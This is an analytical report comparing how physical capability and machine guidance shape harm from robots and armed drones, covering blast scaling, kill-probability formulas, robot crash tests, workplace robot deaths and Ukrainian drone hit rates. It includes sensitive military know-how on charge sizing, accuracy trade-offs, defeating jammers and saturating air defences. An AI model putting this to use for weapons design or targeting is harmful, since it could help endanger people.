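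The ladder is a poor guide to injury on its own, however. The toppling robot has slightly more energy than a 9 mm pistol bullet, but it delivers that energy over a larger area and a much longer time. Time makes an even bigger difference with stored energy. A kilogram of TNT holds about as much energy as a 1.2 kilowatt-hour battery, roughly what a full-size humanoid carries. The robot's motors use that energy over an hour or more, while the explosive releases it in about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

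Most of an explosion's energy also misses any particular person. At 10 m, the energy has spread over a sphere with a surface of about 1,250 square metres, and a person standing there covers less than a thousandth of it. A bullet that hits can transfer most of its energy to one person, so the explosive's 7,600-fold advantage shrinks a great deal with distance.

### Why eight times the explosive only doubles the reach

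An explosion pushes energy into a growing ball of air. Pressure is, in effect, energy per unit of volume, and the volume of a ball grows with the cube of its radius. A ball with twice the radius holds eight times as much air, so reaching the same pressure in it takes eight times as much energy. Engineers express this as a scaled distance:

Z = r / W^(1/3)

Here r is the distance in metres and W is the mass of TNT in kilograms. Peak pressure is the same wherever Z is the same, so the peak pressure 5 m from one kilogram of TNT is the same as that 10 m from eight kilograms or 50 m from a tonne.

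Bertram Hopkinson and Carl Cranz usually get the credit for this rule, which dates from the early twentieth century. It holds over a very wide range of explosion sizes. *Radical scaling* (2025) compares large explosions with tiny laser-induced ones, in which the shock may weaken into an ordinary sound wave within millimetres or centimetres. Their curves largely overlap once distance and time are in scaled units. *Blast wave kinematics* (2021) plots explosions from gram-sized charges to thermonuclear blasts of several megatons on the same graph. Researchers can also use the rule in reverse to estimate an explosion's size from the damage, as *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (2025) does for the 2020 Beirut explosion.

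Under this rule, the reach of a blast grows much more slowly than the payload. If a Reaper's 1,701 kg of bombs were all explosive and went off at one point, a given pressure would reach only about 38 times as far as it would from a mine with 30 grams of explosive. When Russia raised the Geran's warhead from about 50 kg to about 90 kg, an 80% increase, the distance to a given pressure grew by about 22% and the area within that distance by about 48%.

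A larger charge also produces a longer pressure pulse. *A Novel Methodology for Evaluating Positive Phase Blast Wave Loading Parameters* (2026) scales the duration by the same cube root, so at equal pressure the pulse from a charge eight times as large lasts twice as long. A heavy wall may survive a short pulse but fail under a longer one. The simple rule describes an explosion in the open, so it doesn't account for walls and hills reflecting the wave.

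Unlike blast, fragments spread over a surface rather than through a volume, so the number crossing each square metre falls with the square of the distance. If a weapon eight times as large threw eight times as many fragments at the same speed, and the air did not slow them, a given density of fragments would reach about 2.8 times as far. Air drag reduces this gain, probably bringing it closer to the blast rule.

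The area exposed to a given blast pressure grows more slowly than the mass of the charge, so eight one-kilogram charges spaced apart cover twice as much ground at that pressure as one eight-kilogram charge. This is one physical reason why large numbers of small drones can do so much damage. It does not apply to a bridge or a deep bunker, which may withstand any number of small charges.

### What a more accurate weapon is worth

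Shots at the same point scatter. Suppose that the errors in the two directions are independent and equally large, that they centre on the target and that they follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation in each direction, the chance of missing by more than a distance R is exp(−R²/2σ²). Weapons specialists usually describe the scatter by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the shots fall. The CEP is 1.18 times σ under these assumptions. Putting it into the expression gives the single-shot formula:

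P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

P is the chance that one shot destroys the target, and R is now the damage radius. The formula assumes that a shot destroys every target inside R and leaves every target outside it unharmed. Washburn (2002) derives it in *Notes on Firing Theory*, written for students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and calls this kind of weapon a "cookie cutter".

| Damage radius divided by CEP | Chance of destroying the target | With twice the explosive | With half the miss distance |
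|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 24% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 2 | 94% | 99% | Almost 100% |

P depends only on the ratio of R to the CEP, so halving the CEP raises P as much as doubling the damage radius R. By the cube-root rule, doubling R takes eight times the explosive. Halving the CEP therefore raises P as much as using eight times the explosive, and cutting the CEP to a quarter raises it as much as using 64 times the explosive.

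Extra weapons can also make up for poor accuracy. If the shots are independent, multiplying their separate chances of missing gives the chance that all of them miss. Four shots that each have a 16% chance of hitting therefore give a 50% chance of at least one hit, the same as one shot with half the miss distance. In Washburn's nuclear example, a one-megaton weapon with a CEP of a quarter of a nautical mile has a 49% chance of destroying a strongly protected target. With a CEP of one nautical mile, it would take sixteen such weapons to match that chance.

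In 1974 Kosta Tsipis used the same arithmetic to compare the superpowers' nuclear arsenals. On a measure that combines explosive yield with accuracy, the United States scored 22,000 and the Soviet Union 4,000. The Soviet arsenal could destroy a larger total area, but its weapons were much less accurate.

This is the strongest physical argument against the claim that harm depends only on physical capability and not on machine intelligence. Increasing the payload of an FPV drone that carries 1 to 3 kg eightfold would require a different and much more expensive aircraft. A camera, a small computer and better software add little weight by comparison.

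But the formula does not depend on where the accuracy comes from. A skilled operator with a clear picture can bring a drone as close as software can, and the operators in Haiti evidently did so often enough to kill more than a thousand people. Accuracy is evidence against the strong claim only where the machine's own guidance gets the weapon closer than a person would, which can happen when jamming cuts the video in the last few hundred metres. Better guidance also adds little once the damage radius is twice the CEP, as the last row of the table shows.

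### Where the formula fits badly

The cookie-cutter model's sharp edge at R is unrealistic, especially for weapons that wound with fragments. Washburn gives another model in which damage fades gradually with distance and P = b²/(b² + σ²), where b measures the reach of the damage. A weapon with b equal to σ has a 50% chance of success, and halving σ raises it to 80%. The gain is smaller than in the cookie-cutter model, but P again depends only on a ratio, here b/σ. If b grows with the cube root of the explosive, halving σ still raises P as much as using eight times the explosive.

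Steered weapons depart from the formula in a different way. An FPV drone that keeps its link tends to arrive within a metre or so of the point the operator chose, while one that loses it may come down a hundred metres away. The misses do not form a bell curve, so a CEP describes them badly. Counting hits, as drone crews do, is more useful. Some targets also have to be struck directly because a small charge would not damage them from a distance. The damage radius is then roughly the size of the target, and extra explosive does little to make up for a miss.

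Errors that all the shots share are a more serious problem. Washburn distinguishes the scatter of individual shots from a bias that moves the whole group, such as a mistake about where the target is. If planners send ten Shaheds to the coordinates of a truck that has left, all ten may land close together in the wrong place. Better steering or more drones aimed at the same point would not help. Either a person watching live video or software that can recognise the truck has to find it again.

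Accuracy can reduce harm or increase it. A weapon with half the miss distance needs only an eighth of the explosive for the same chance of destroying its target, and with that smaller charge the area in which it endangers bystanders shrinks to a quarter. Bystanders' safety then depends on whether users choose the smaller charge or keep the old one and attack in places they would previously have avoided.

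### From one shot to expected harm

The simple arithmetic of weapons launched, hit rate and harm per hit becomes more useful if the hit rate is split in two:

expected harm = number sent × chance of arriving × chance of hitting × harm per hit

The chance of hitting now refers only to weapons that arrive. A drone can fail to arrive because it runs out of battery, loses its way, breaks down or is stopped by air defences, and most of these failures have nothing to do with its aim. Payload and mobility, both physical capabilities, affect different terms of the product than guidance and decision-making do.

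| Factor | Payload | Mobility | Guidance | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sent | Heavier weapons cost more, so there are fewer | Range determines how many launch sites are in reach | Expensive sensors raise the price | One operator per weapon limits how many can fly at once |
| Chance of arriving | A heavy load shortens the range | Range, speed, endurance, strength of the body | Navigation when jamming blocks signals | Choice of route and time |
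| Chance of hitting | A larger damage radius forgives a larger miss | Agility in the last seconds | Smaller miss distance | Finding the right target in the right place |
| Harm per hit | Energy released | Little effect | Little effect after a hit | What or whom the weapon hits |

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors compare. An army sends 100 drones, each at a different target, and 40% arrive. The damage radius is half the CEP, so 16% of the drones that arrive destroy their targets. On average, the army would destroy about 6 targets. Putting eight times as much explosive in each drone would raise this to 20, and so would halving the miss distance. Getting every drone through the defences, with nothing else changed, would raise it to 16. Sending 400 drones at 400 targets would raise it to about 25, if the defences stopped the same share.

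That last condition often fails in a way that favours larger numbers, because defenders have limited missiles and crews. If they could shoot down exactly 80 drones in a night, an attack with 100 would get 20 through and an attack with 200 would get 120 through. Doubling the number of drones would multiply the arrivals by six. Real defences do not have such a sharp limit, and they can grow. Still, adding drones can bring increasing returns, while adding explosive always brings diminishing returns. This arithmetic applies less to a defender who relies only on jamming, since one jammer can affect many drones at once.

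Improving one factor can also worsen another. A fibre-optic cable, for example, makes a drone more likely to reach its target but reduces the amount of explosive it can carry. By the cube-root rule, a drone with half the explosive keeps 79% of its blast radius. That reduction is usually worthwhile if the drone would otherwise have lost its signal.

Decision-making limits how many remote-controlled drones an army can send, because each one needs its own operator. An army with 1,000 trained operators can fly at most 1,000 of these drones at once, however many its factories build. Software that let one person supervise five drones would raise the limit to 5,000, and this improvement in decision-making would look like a gain in number.

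The choice of target can matter more than energy, reach or accuracy. The same charge may kill nobody in an empty building and many people in a full one, and a hit on an ammunition truck can release far more energy than the drone carried. The person or software that picks the target largely determines how many people are there when the weapon arrives.

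## Injuries from unarmed robots: crash tests and workplace deaths

Unarmed robots also injure and kill people through their mass, speed and motor force, as laboratory crash tests and records of workplace deaths show.

### Hitting a person who is free to move

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested whether robot arms could safely share a workspace with people. At the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, they drove a 14 kg robot arm into the head, neck and chest of a standard car-crash dummy at speeds up to 2 m/s. They then tested three industrial arms weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg on a simplified dummy head (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009, *Requirements for Safe Robots*).

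Their main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which the car industry uses:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, and testers pick the interval that gives the highest score. A common limit in car testing is 1,000. A simulated hit by the 14 kg arm at 2 m/s scored about 29. The 2,350 kg arm scored 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, which correspond to 1.2% and 3.6% chances of a serious head injury. The exponent makes scores rise steeply with speed. Going from 2.9 to 3.7 m/s should multiply the score by 1.84, and the measured scores rose by a factor of 1.82.

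The engineers also ran the 14 kg arm into a volunteer's chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s, and into the volunteer's head at up to 1.5 m/s, without causing injury. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s, a speed that robot arms rarely reach.

Mass made much less difference than the engineers expected. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is

F = v × √(K × μ), with μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

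where v is the speed, K is the stiffness of the contact, m_r is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, and m_h is the mass of the body part. When the robot is much heavier than the head, μ is almost equal to the mass of the head, and making the robot heavier adds practically nothing. An effective mass of 17 kg already produces 90% of the greatest possible force. Haddadin and his co-authors compare a hit from an infinitely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed. At 2 m/s, a brisk walk, that hurts but is unlikely to kill.

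A blow with a low HIC score can still cause injury, because the criterion mainly separates life-threatening head injuries from the rest. Haddadin and colleagues calculated, on cautious assumptions, that a heavy arm could break some facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s, while the forehead could withstand a blow at about 2 m/s. They thought these estimates might overstate the danger by a factor of about two.

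Software that reacted to contact did not soften these blows. The 14 kg arm detected collisions through sensors in its joints, but the force on the head peaked and faded within 6 to 10 milliseconds, too quickly for the motors to take the energy out of the arm. The injury scores stayed the same even when the engineers triggered the reaction from a sensor at the point of impact, which is about as fast as detection can be. Soft padding did help. Software that detects a person and slows the arm before contact could also help, but the tests did not cover that.

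### Clamping and cutting

When a person's head is against a wall or a table, however, it cannot move away, so the robot's full effective mass counts in the formula and the force keeps growing as the robot gets heavier. The DLR engineers simulated such collisions at 2 m/s, with each arm braking as hard as it could.

| Arm | Effective mass at contact | Free hit: share of the greatest possible force | Clamped upper jaw | Clamped forehead |
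|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | About 4 kg | 71% | 1.2 kN, breaks | 3.5 kN, holds |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 87% | 2.2 kN, breaks | 6.9 kN, breaks |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 5.1 kN, breaks | 16.3 kN, breaks |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | Almost 100% | 23.6 kN, breaks | 86.3 kN, breaks |

The third column applies the formula to a head of about 4 kg. The force in a free hit rises by about 40% from the lightest arm to the heaviest, while the force on a clamped forehead rises 25-fold. The simulations are valid only until a bone breaks, and the heavier arms could then go on to kill. The engineers concluded that a large robot can kill a person by clamping either the head or the chest.

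A light arm can also crush someone slowly. When it is almost fully stretched out, its joints act like a lever and turn a small motor force into a very large one at the tip. In the DLR analysis, a rigid arm within 27 cm of full stretch could break an upper jaw, which takes about 660 newtons (N). Collision detection reduced this distance to about 2 cm, and a more sensitive setting kept the simulated force below the breaking point. The software worked here because the clamping was slow enough for it to react.

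A sharp tool can make even a light, slow robot arm dangerous, because it concentrates the force on a tiny area. For *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) tested an arm holding such tools on a block of silicone, a dead pig's leg and the study leader's own arm (Live Science, *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*). At only 0.25 m/s, and with no collision response, a kitchen knife went 35 mm into the silicone with a force of 220 N, about a third of the force that breaks an upper jaw. Collision detection could stop the arm before it did serious damage. The knife is a payload like an explosive charge, though a far weaker one.

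### Limits on force and pressure

The 2006 version of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, allowed a robot to work beside people if its tool moved no faster than 0.25 m/s, its power stayed below 80 watts, or its force stayed below 150 N. The DLR engineers considered these limits too strict for blunt impacts, by more than a factor of ten, and too loose for some tools.

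ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set contact limits for 29 locations on the body. They are meant to keep contact below the level that causes pain, which is much lower than the level that causes injury. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, traces the values to a University of Mainz study that tested the onset of pain in 100 people. Not all of them have such a solid basis. A later report from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, describes the existing limits as preliminary values taken from a literature survey and never checked on human subjects, and proposes replacements based on tests with more than 100 people.

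The specification sets separate limits for clamping and for a brief push, because a person who is only pushed can move away. The limit for a hand is 140 N when clamped and 280 N when briefly pushed. The limit for a clamped face is 65 N, about a tenth of the force that breaks an upper jaw. Each location also has a pressure limit, which matters for edges and corners. A robot must stay within both the force and pressure limits, because a padded arm can keep the pressure low and still knock someone over.

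The same spring formula converts a force limit into a speed limit. Suppose a robot may push a person's chest with at most 280 N, the chest has a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, and the trunk has an effective mass of 40 kg. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may then move at up to 0.63 m/s, and one with an effective mass of 50 kg at up to 0.38 m/s.

These rules apply however intelligent the robot is. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for people who install such robots, recommends measuring force and pressure with an instrument that imitates the springiness of the body part. Installers may rely on software that limits force or speed only if it qualifies as a safety function, meaning that it meets a set standard of reliability. Otherwise they have to assume the worst case when measuring. The guide also tells installers to keep the robot away from the head and neck,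 and says that large, heavy or angular workpieces are unsuitable for collaborative work.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066, and Part 2 of the standard now contains the limit values, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The standard does not apply to military robots, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025—Robots And Robotic Devices Safety*, although their makers could use its principles.

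A weak robot can meet the force limits and still be unsafe. At a 2016 safety conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife would be acceptable next to people, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. Safety assessors therefore have to judge the robot together with its tool, its workpiece and the job.

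### How industrial robots have killed people

In 1979 a robot arm that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, the first person known to have died this way in the United States. The robot kept working, and no one found him for half an hour. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, died when a robot's arm pushed him against another machine.

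In 1984 an American die-casting worker entered a robot's work area without shutting off the power, and the back of the robot crushed him against a fixed pole. CDC (1985), the US public health agency's report on the case, noted that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised that the pole was dangerous. The barrier around the robot was probably better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry. The agency believed this was the first documented robot-related death in the country, although Williams had died five years earlier.

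The best national count is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which found 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, who worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the descriptions in a federal database of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each case by hand.

| Circumstance | Deaths, out of 41 |
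|---|---|
| Robot was stationary | 34 |
| Robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Someone was maintaining the robot | At least 24 |
| Equipment caught or compressed the person | 25 |
| An object or equipment struck the person, without trapping them | 5 |

The categories overlap, so the rows do not add up to 41. The last two rows agree well with the DLR tests, since five times as many people died from being caught or compressed as from a blow alone. Typical victims were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault inside the robot's cage. One worker was on top of a moulding machine's robot, looking for tools, when the machine started its next cycle. A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

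Most of these accidents could have happened with a simple robot that was working properly. The robot made its normal movement, and its control system did not detect that a person was in the way. More sensing might have saved some of the victims, as might switching off the power, the measure Layne recommends most strongly for traditional robots.

Layne believes his search missed some deaths, because many descriptions were short and there is no agreed definition of a robot. An earlier NIOSH count, reported in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The two counts probably differ because they used different definitions, but the gap shows how uncertain the total is. The deaths Layne found rose only from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13, although factories worldwide were installing about eight times as many robots a year by the end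 of that period. NIOSH still cited his study as its source in the October 2026 update of its overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*. Newer research has looked at non-fatal injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, emphasises finger amputations and calls for systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, grabbed a worker and crushed him to death against a metal plate. Volkswagen initially blamed human error. In *Robots can't kill you* (2015), the philosopher Ron Chrisley objected to headlines about a robot killing a worker, arguing that a robot can kill only in the sense that a hurricane, a car or a gun can. He also thought it was confused to blame human error "rather than" the robot, since a fault in the robot would also have been somebody's error.

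Nobody in these records was attacked, so they are limited evidence about armed robots. An attacker using a robot arm could choose the fastest speed, the sharpest tool and the most vulnerable part of the body, so a single contact would probably be far more dangerous than in an accident. But most of the robots were bolted to the floor, and their victims had come within reach to do a job. People who knew that such a machine was dangerous could stay away, so an attacker would need a robot that could find and follow them.

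### Walking robots

Humanoid robots that walk around homes and workplaces can injure people when they fall. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. He explains that when these stiff machines start to tip, powerful motors pump energy into their legs to restore balance. If that fails, the metal legs still have the energy and swing fast, hitting anyone in their way. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, but he has also built humanoids himself and once stood much too close to one when it fell.

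Brooks argues that the safety of small humanoids is little evidence that large ones are safe. Doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by eight, and he concludes that the robot then needs eight times as much energy. That is right for two robots moving at the same speed, but a fall involves 16 times as much energy because the larger robot's centre of mass also drops twice as far. Loeb's *Breaking bones and robots* (2013) similarly finds that collision forces grow with the third or even the fourth power of size, while the strength of the structure grows only with the square.

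The 70 kg robot on the energy ladder releases about 620 joules (J) when it topples. A half-size copy would weigh just under 9 kg and release about 39 J. In the drop tests on cadaver heads that the DLR engineers cite, fractures were unusual below 50 J, and energies above 200 J damaged blood vessels in the head. The small robot is therefore below the range where skulls usually break, and the large one is far above it. Only part of a falling robot's energy would reach a person's head, so 620 J is an upper bound for a simple fall, though the motors can add more.

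A falling robot also moves faster than the arms in the DLR tests. If a 1.8 m robot tips over like a rigid post, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. That is more than three times the speed at which the engineers considered a blow to a head that is free to move unlikely to be life-threatening, and the robot would also clamp a person lying down against the floor.

Robert Gruendel, former principal robotic safety engineer at Figure AI, an American company that plans to put humanoid robots in homes, sued the company for wrongful dismissal in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He alleges that he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that the company dismissed him in September, days after his most detailed complaints. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), the lawsuit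 refers to impact tests in which the company's F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. It also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. The punch left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door, according to Futurism.

Figure said that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called the allegations false and promised to discredit them in court. The test results are therefore one side's account. They are physically plausible, since the simulated 54 kg industrial arm, moving at only 2 m/s, exceeded the force needed to break a clamped forehead. But the force needed to break a skull depends heavily on the area of contact, and the force a robot produces depends on whether what it hits can move away. A robot that reaches twice the breaking force against a fixed sensor might do much less harm to a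 person standing in the open.

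## How often armed drones hit, with and without automatic guidance

The strong claim is wrong if better machine guidance clearly raises the hit rate. Ukraine is the best place to check, because both sides fly huge numbers of similar small drones, some with terminal guidance and some without. But few of the reported hit rates come from controlled trials.

### When a pilot steers all the way

Ukrainian operators told CSIS, for its 2025 study of the country's drones, that missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only about 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50%. Watling and Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, gave a slightly higher success rate in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025). They estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach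 their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. They describe their report as field notes, not an academic study.

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, gives a more detailed count from statistics he kept during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In 43% of the team's sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded. The team also had to turn down many requests because of weather, technical faults or radio interference. If those count as failures, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30%, a figure that matters more to a commander who wants something hit on a particular day.

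Even 43% may overstate the drones' effectiveness, because most of the team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit, and damaged vehicles rarely drive away. Jajcay estimates that fewer than one mission in ten did something only an FPV drone could have done.

### What terminal guidance adds

Terminal guidance takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar in the Breaking Defense article *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. According to her CSIS study, this raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but the midpoints of its ranges, 15% and 75%, imply a fivefold increase.

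The average number of drones used per hit is one divided by the hit rate. The last column of this table comes from the rule for combining independent shots.

| Hit rate | Whose rate it is | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary crews, low estimate | 10 | 22 |
| 15% | Ordinary crews, high estimate | 6.7 | 15 |
| 43% | Jajcay's team | 2.3 | 5 |
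| 75% | Crews with terminal guidance | 1.3 | 2 |

The study's two findings are consistent, since eight or nine drones per target would fit a hit rate of about 12%. But both come from the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. In a real attack, the drones' chances of hitting also depend on one another. If a jammer beside the target brings down the first drone, it will probably bring down the next 14 too, and 15 ordinary drones are then much less effective than the table suggests.

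One Ukrainian company told CSIS that its guidance module costs around $50 to $100, while Jajcay puts the materials for an ordinary sortie at about $500. At those prices, fifteen ordinary drones would cost about $7,500 and two guided ones at most $1,200. The software would easily pay for itself even if it only doubled the hit rate.

However, the evidence for a fivefold gain comes from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different organisations agreed on the figures, which makes a wild exaggeration less likely. But the manufacturers had systems to sell, and nobody had flown guided and unguided drones at the same targets under the same jamming. Guided drones were also still rare at the time, so the better crews may have got them first.

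An automatically guided drone may also do less damage per hit. According to CSIS, operators expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) reports that suitably modified armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. Five times as many hits on a tank may therefore do much less than five times the harm, but where the drone hits matters little for a supply truck or a soldier in the open.

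### Why drones miss

Jajcay's figures make it possible to estimate how many misses better guidance could prevent.

| What happened | Out of 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| The drone hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| The drone hit the target but did not explode | About 10 |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31 |
| Ukrainian jamming, switched on without warning, brought it down | About 3 |
| Interference from other drones brought it down | At least 3 |
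| Everything else, such as pilot error and dead batteries | At most about 10 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from 100.

According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. These cut the drone's link to its pilot while the pilot is making the final corrections. Terminal guidance still works against them because the software can lock on to the target from farther away. Larger jammers that cover a wide area are harder to overcome, since the drone may lose contact with its pilot before anyone has seen a target. One Ukrainian system therefore has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

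Hills and buildings also block the signal, especially as the drone descends. Jajcay's team sometimes had to fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope its momentum would carry it there, which made it much harder to hit a doorway or window.

Pilots also make mistakes. FPV drones began as racing machines that hobbyists built for agility, and they cannot really hover or fly slowly. The standard Ukrainian course takes about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job. Even experienced ones regularly crashed into trees and power lines. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS, and a truck at 50 km/h covers about 30 to 40 metres in that time.

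Guidance software does little to prevent failures from other causes. Wind, rain, snow and fog ground the drones, and few have cameras that work at night, even though winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours. About a quarter of the drones that Jajcay's team received had a fault that prevented take-off. Nets can stop even well-aimed drones. Nets, bar armour and padding are now ubiquitous on Russian vehicles and positions, according to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* (2025), and Russian infantry train to shoot drones down.

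If software had saved every drone that Jajcay's team lost to jamming and interference, about 90 out of 100 would have arrived instead of 53. With the same share of charges failing to go off, about 73 would have exploded on the target. That makes the 70–80% range that CSIS gives for terminal guidance at least plausible, but only as a best case, and going from 43 to 73 would multiply hits by 1.7, not five. Much of the dispute about how well the software works may be about how poorly the drones and pilots performed without it.

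### Where a pilot does better

Some Ukrainian units have found automatic guidance disappointing. An experienced drone commander told RUSI that his pilots would never use "pixel lock", a common form of terminal guidance, if they could keep the video feed, because it greatly reduces effectiveness against most targets. Operators generally thought it helped against air defence systems, jamming antennas and other drones, which have fairly regular outlines. Another commander, Heorhii Volkov, says in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees confuse the algorithms and that puddles with a metallic glint sometimes register as vehicles, so his operators have to double-check the automatic locks.

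This conflicts less with the CSIS finding than it seems to, because a pilot with a clear picture usually hits more often than the software, and the software hits more often than a pilot who has lost the picture. The average over all missions therefore depends on how much jamming crews face. If crews switch the software on only when the link is failing, that average will make the software look less accurate than it is.

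In September 2026, Ukraine tested drones from seven manufacturers against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone flew 2 km and locked on to the vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and the pilot then let go of the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

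A system that hits 75% of the time would have an 84% chance of passing such a test, or about six passes out of seven on average. A system that hits 15% of the time would have only a 6% chance. The result therefore supports the higher figure under test conditions. But the ministry mentions neither jamming nor a comparison group of pilots steering by hand, and a good pilot with a clear signal might also have passed.

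### How widely crews use it in 2026

Terminal guidance is no longer rare. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the beginning of 2026 and the test, and that its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. It gives no totals, so guided drones could still be a minority. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) thinks that Jajcay's complaints about jamming were fair at the time but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem. Short-range FPV drones got terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones that attack supply lines far behind the front followed in 2026.

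Fixed-wing drones show most clearly what software can add. The American-developed Hornet costs around $5,000, carries a 5 kg warhead and flies up to 200 km, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). It can steer itself into a moving truck after the operator loses control. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Without homing software, the same drone could still fly up to 200 km, but it would often miss a moving truck when the link failed.

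It is less clear how many Russian drones have such software. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reported that Russia had just begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. Russia has since used drones that pick their own targets, including those that killed the civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Experts in Ukraine still expect a person to be involved. One said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 km on its own could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

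### A cable instead of software

The Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025* reports that Russia pioneered the use of FPV drones on fibre-optic cables to get around jamming. Russia used them in large numbers to drive Ukrainian forces out of its Kursk region, then along the whole front from 2025. Both armies now fly them, but Russia makes more. It doubled production in September 2025, according to *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

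A drone controlled through a cable needs no machine intelligence, and its pilot sees the target until impact. In Jajcay's breakdown, a cable would have saved the same 37 sorties as perfect guidance software, so at best it would also give about 73 hits in 100. Some drones would still fail because their cable snagged on an obstacle. The pilot also cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle, and several operators told Jajcay that they avoided these drones for that reason. But because the drone doesn't need a radio that uses a lot of power, it can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

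Fibre-optic cable weakens one argument against the strong claim. If most of the gain from terminal guidance comes from defeating jammers, a few kilometres of cable can provide much of it. The jammed drones mainly lacked contact with their pilots, rather than intelligence. When Volkov spoke to CEPA, the simpler fibre-optic drones still dominated the battlefield.

Unlike a cable, however, software weighs little, does not limit range, and frees the pilot as soon as the drone has locked on. The price gap has also widened. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that 10 km of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone. A 50 km spool has since risen from about $300 to about $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent, which notes that Ukraine depends on cable much less than Russia does. The spool now costs at least 25 times as much as the guidance module that CSIS describes.

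### Long-range drones and the defences they face

For long-range attack drones, the main difficulty is reaching the target. On the night of 2 June 2026, Russia launched 656 of them along with 73 missiles. The Ukrainian air force reported that 33 of the drones struck, or about 5%, compared with 33 of the missiles, or 45%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). If the 656 included unarmed decoys, as Ukrainian counts often do, the rate for armed drones was higher. The figure also counts any strike, whether or not it hit the intended target.

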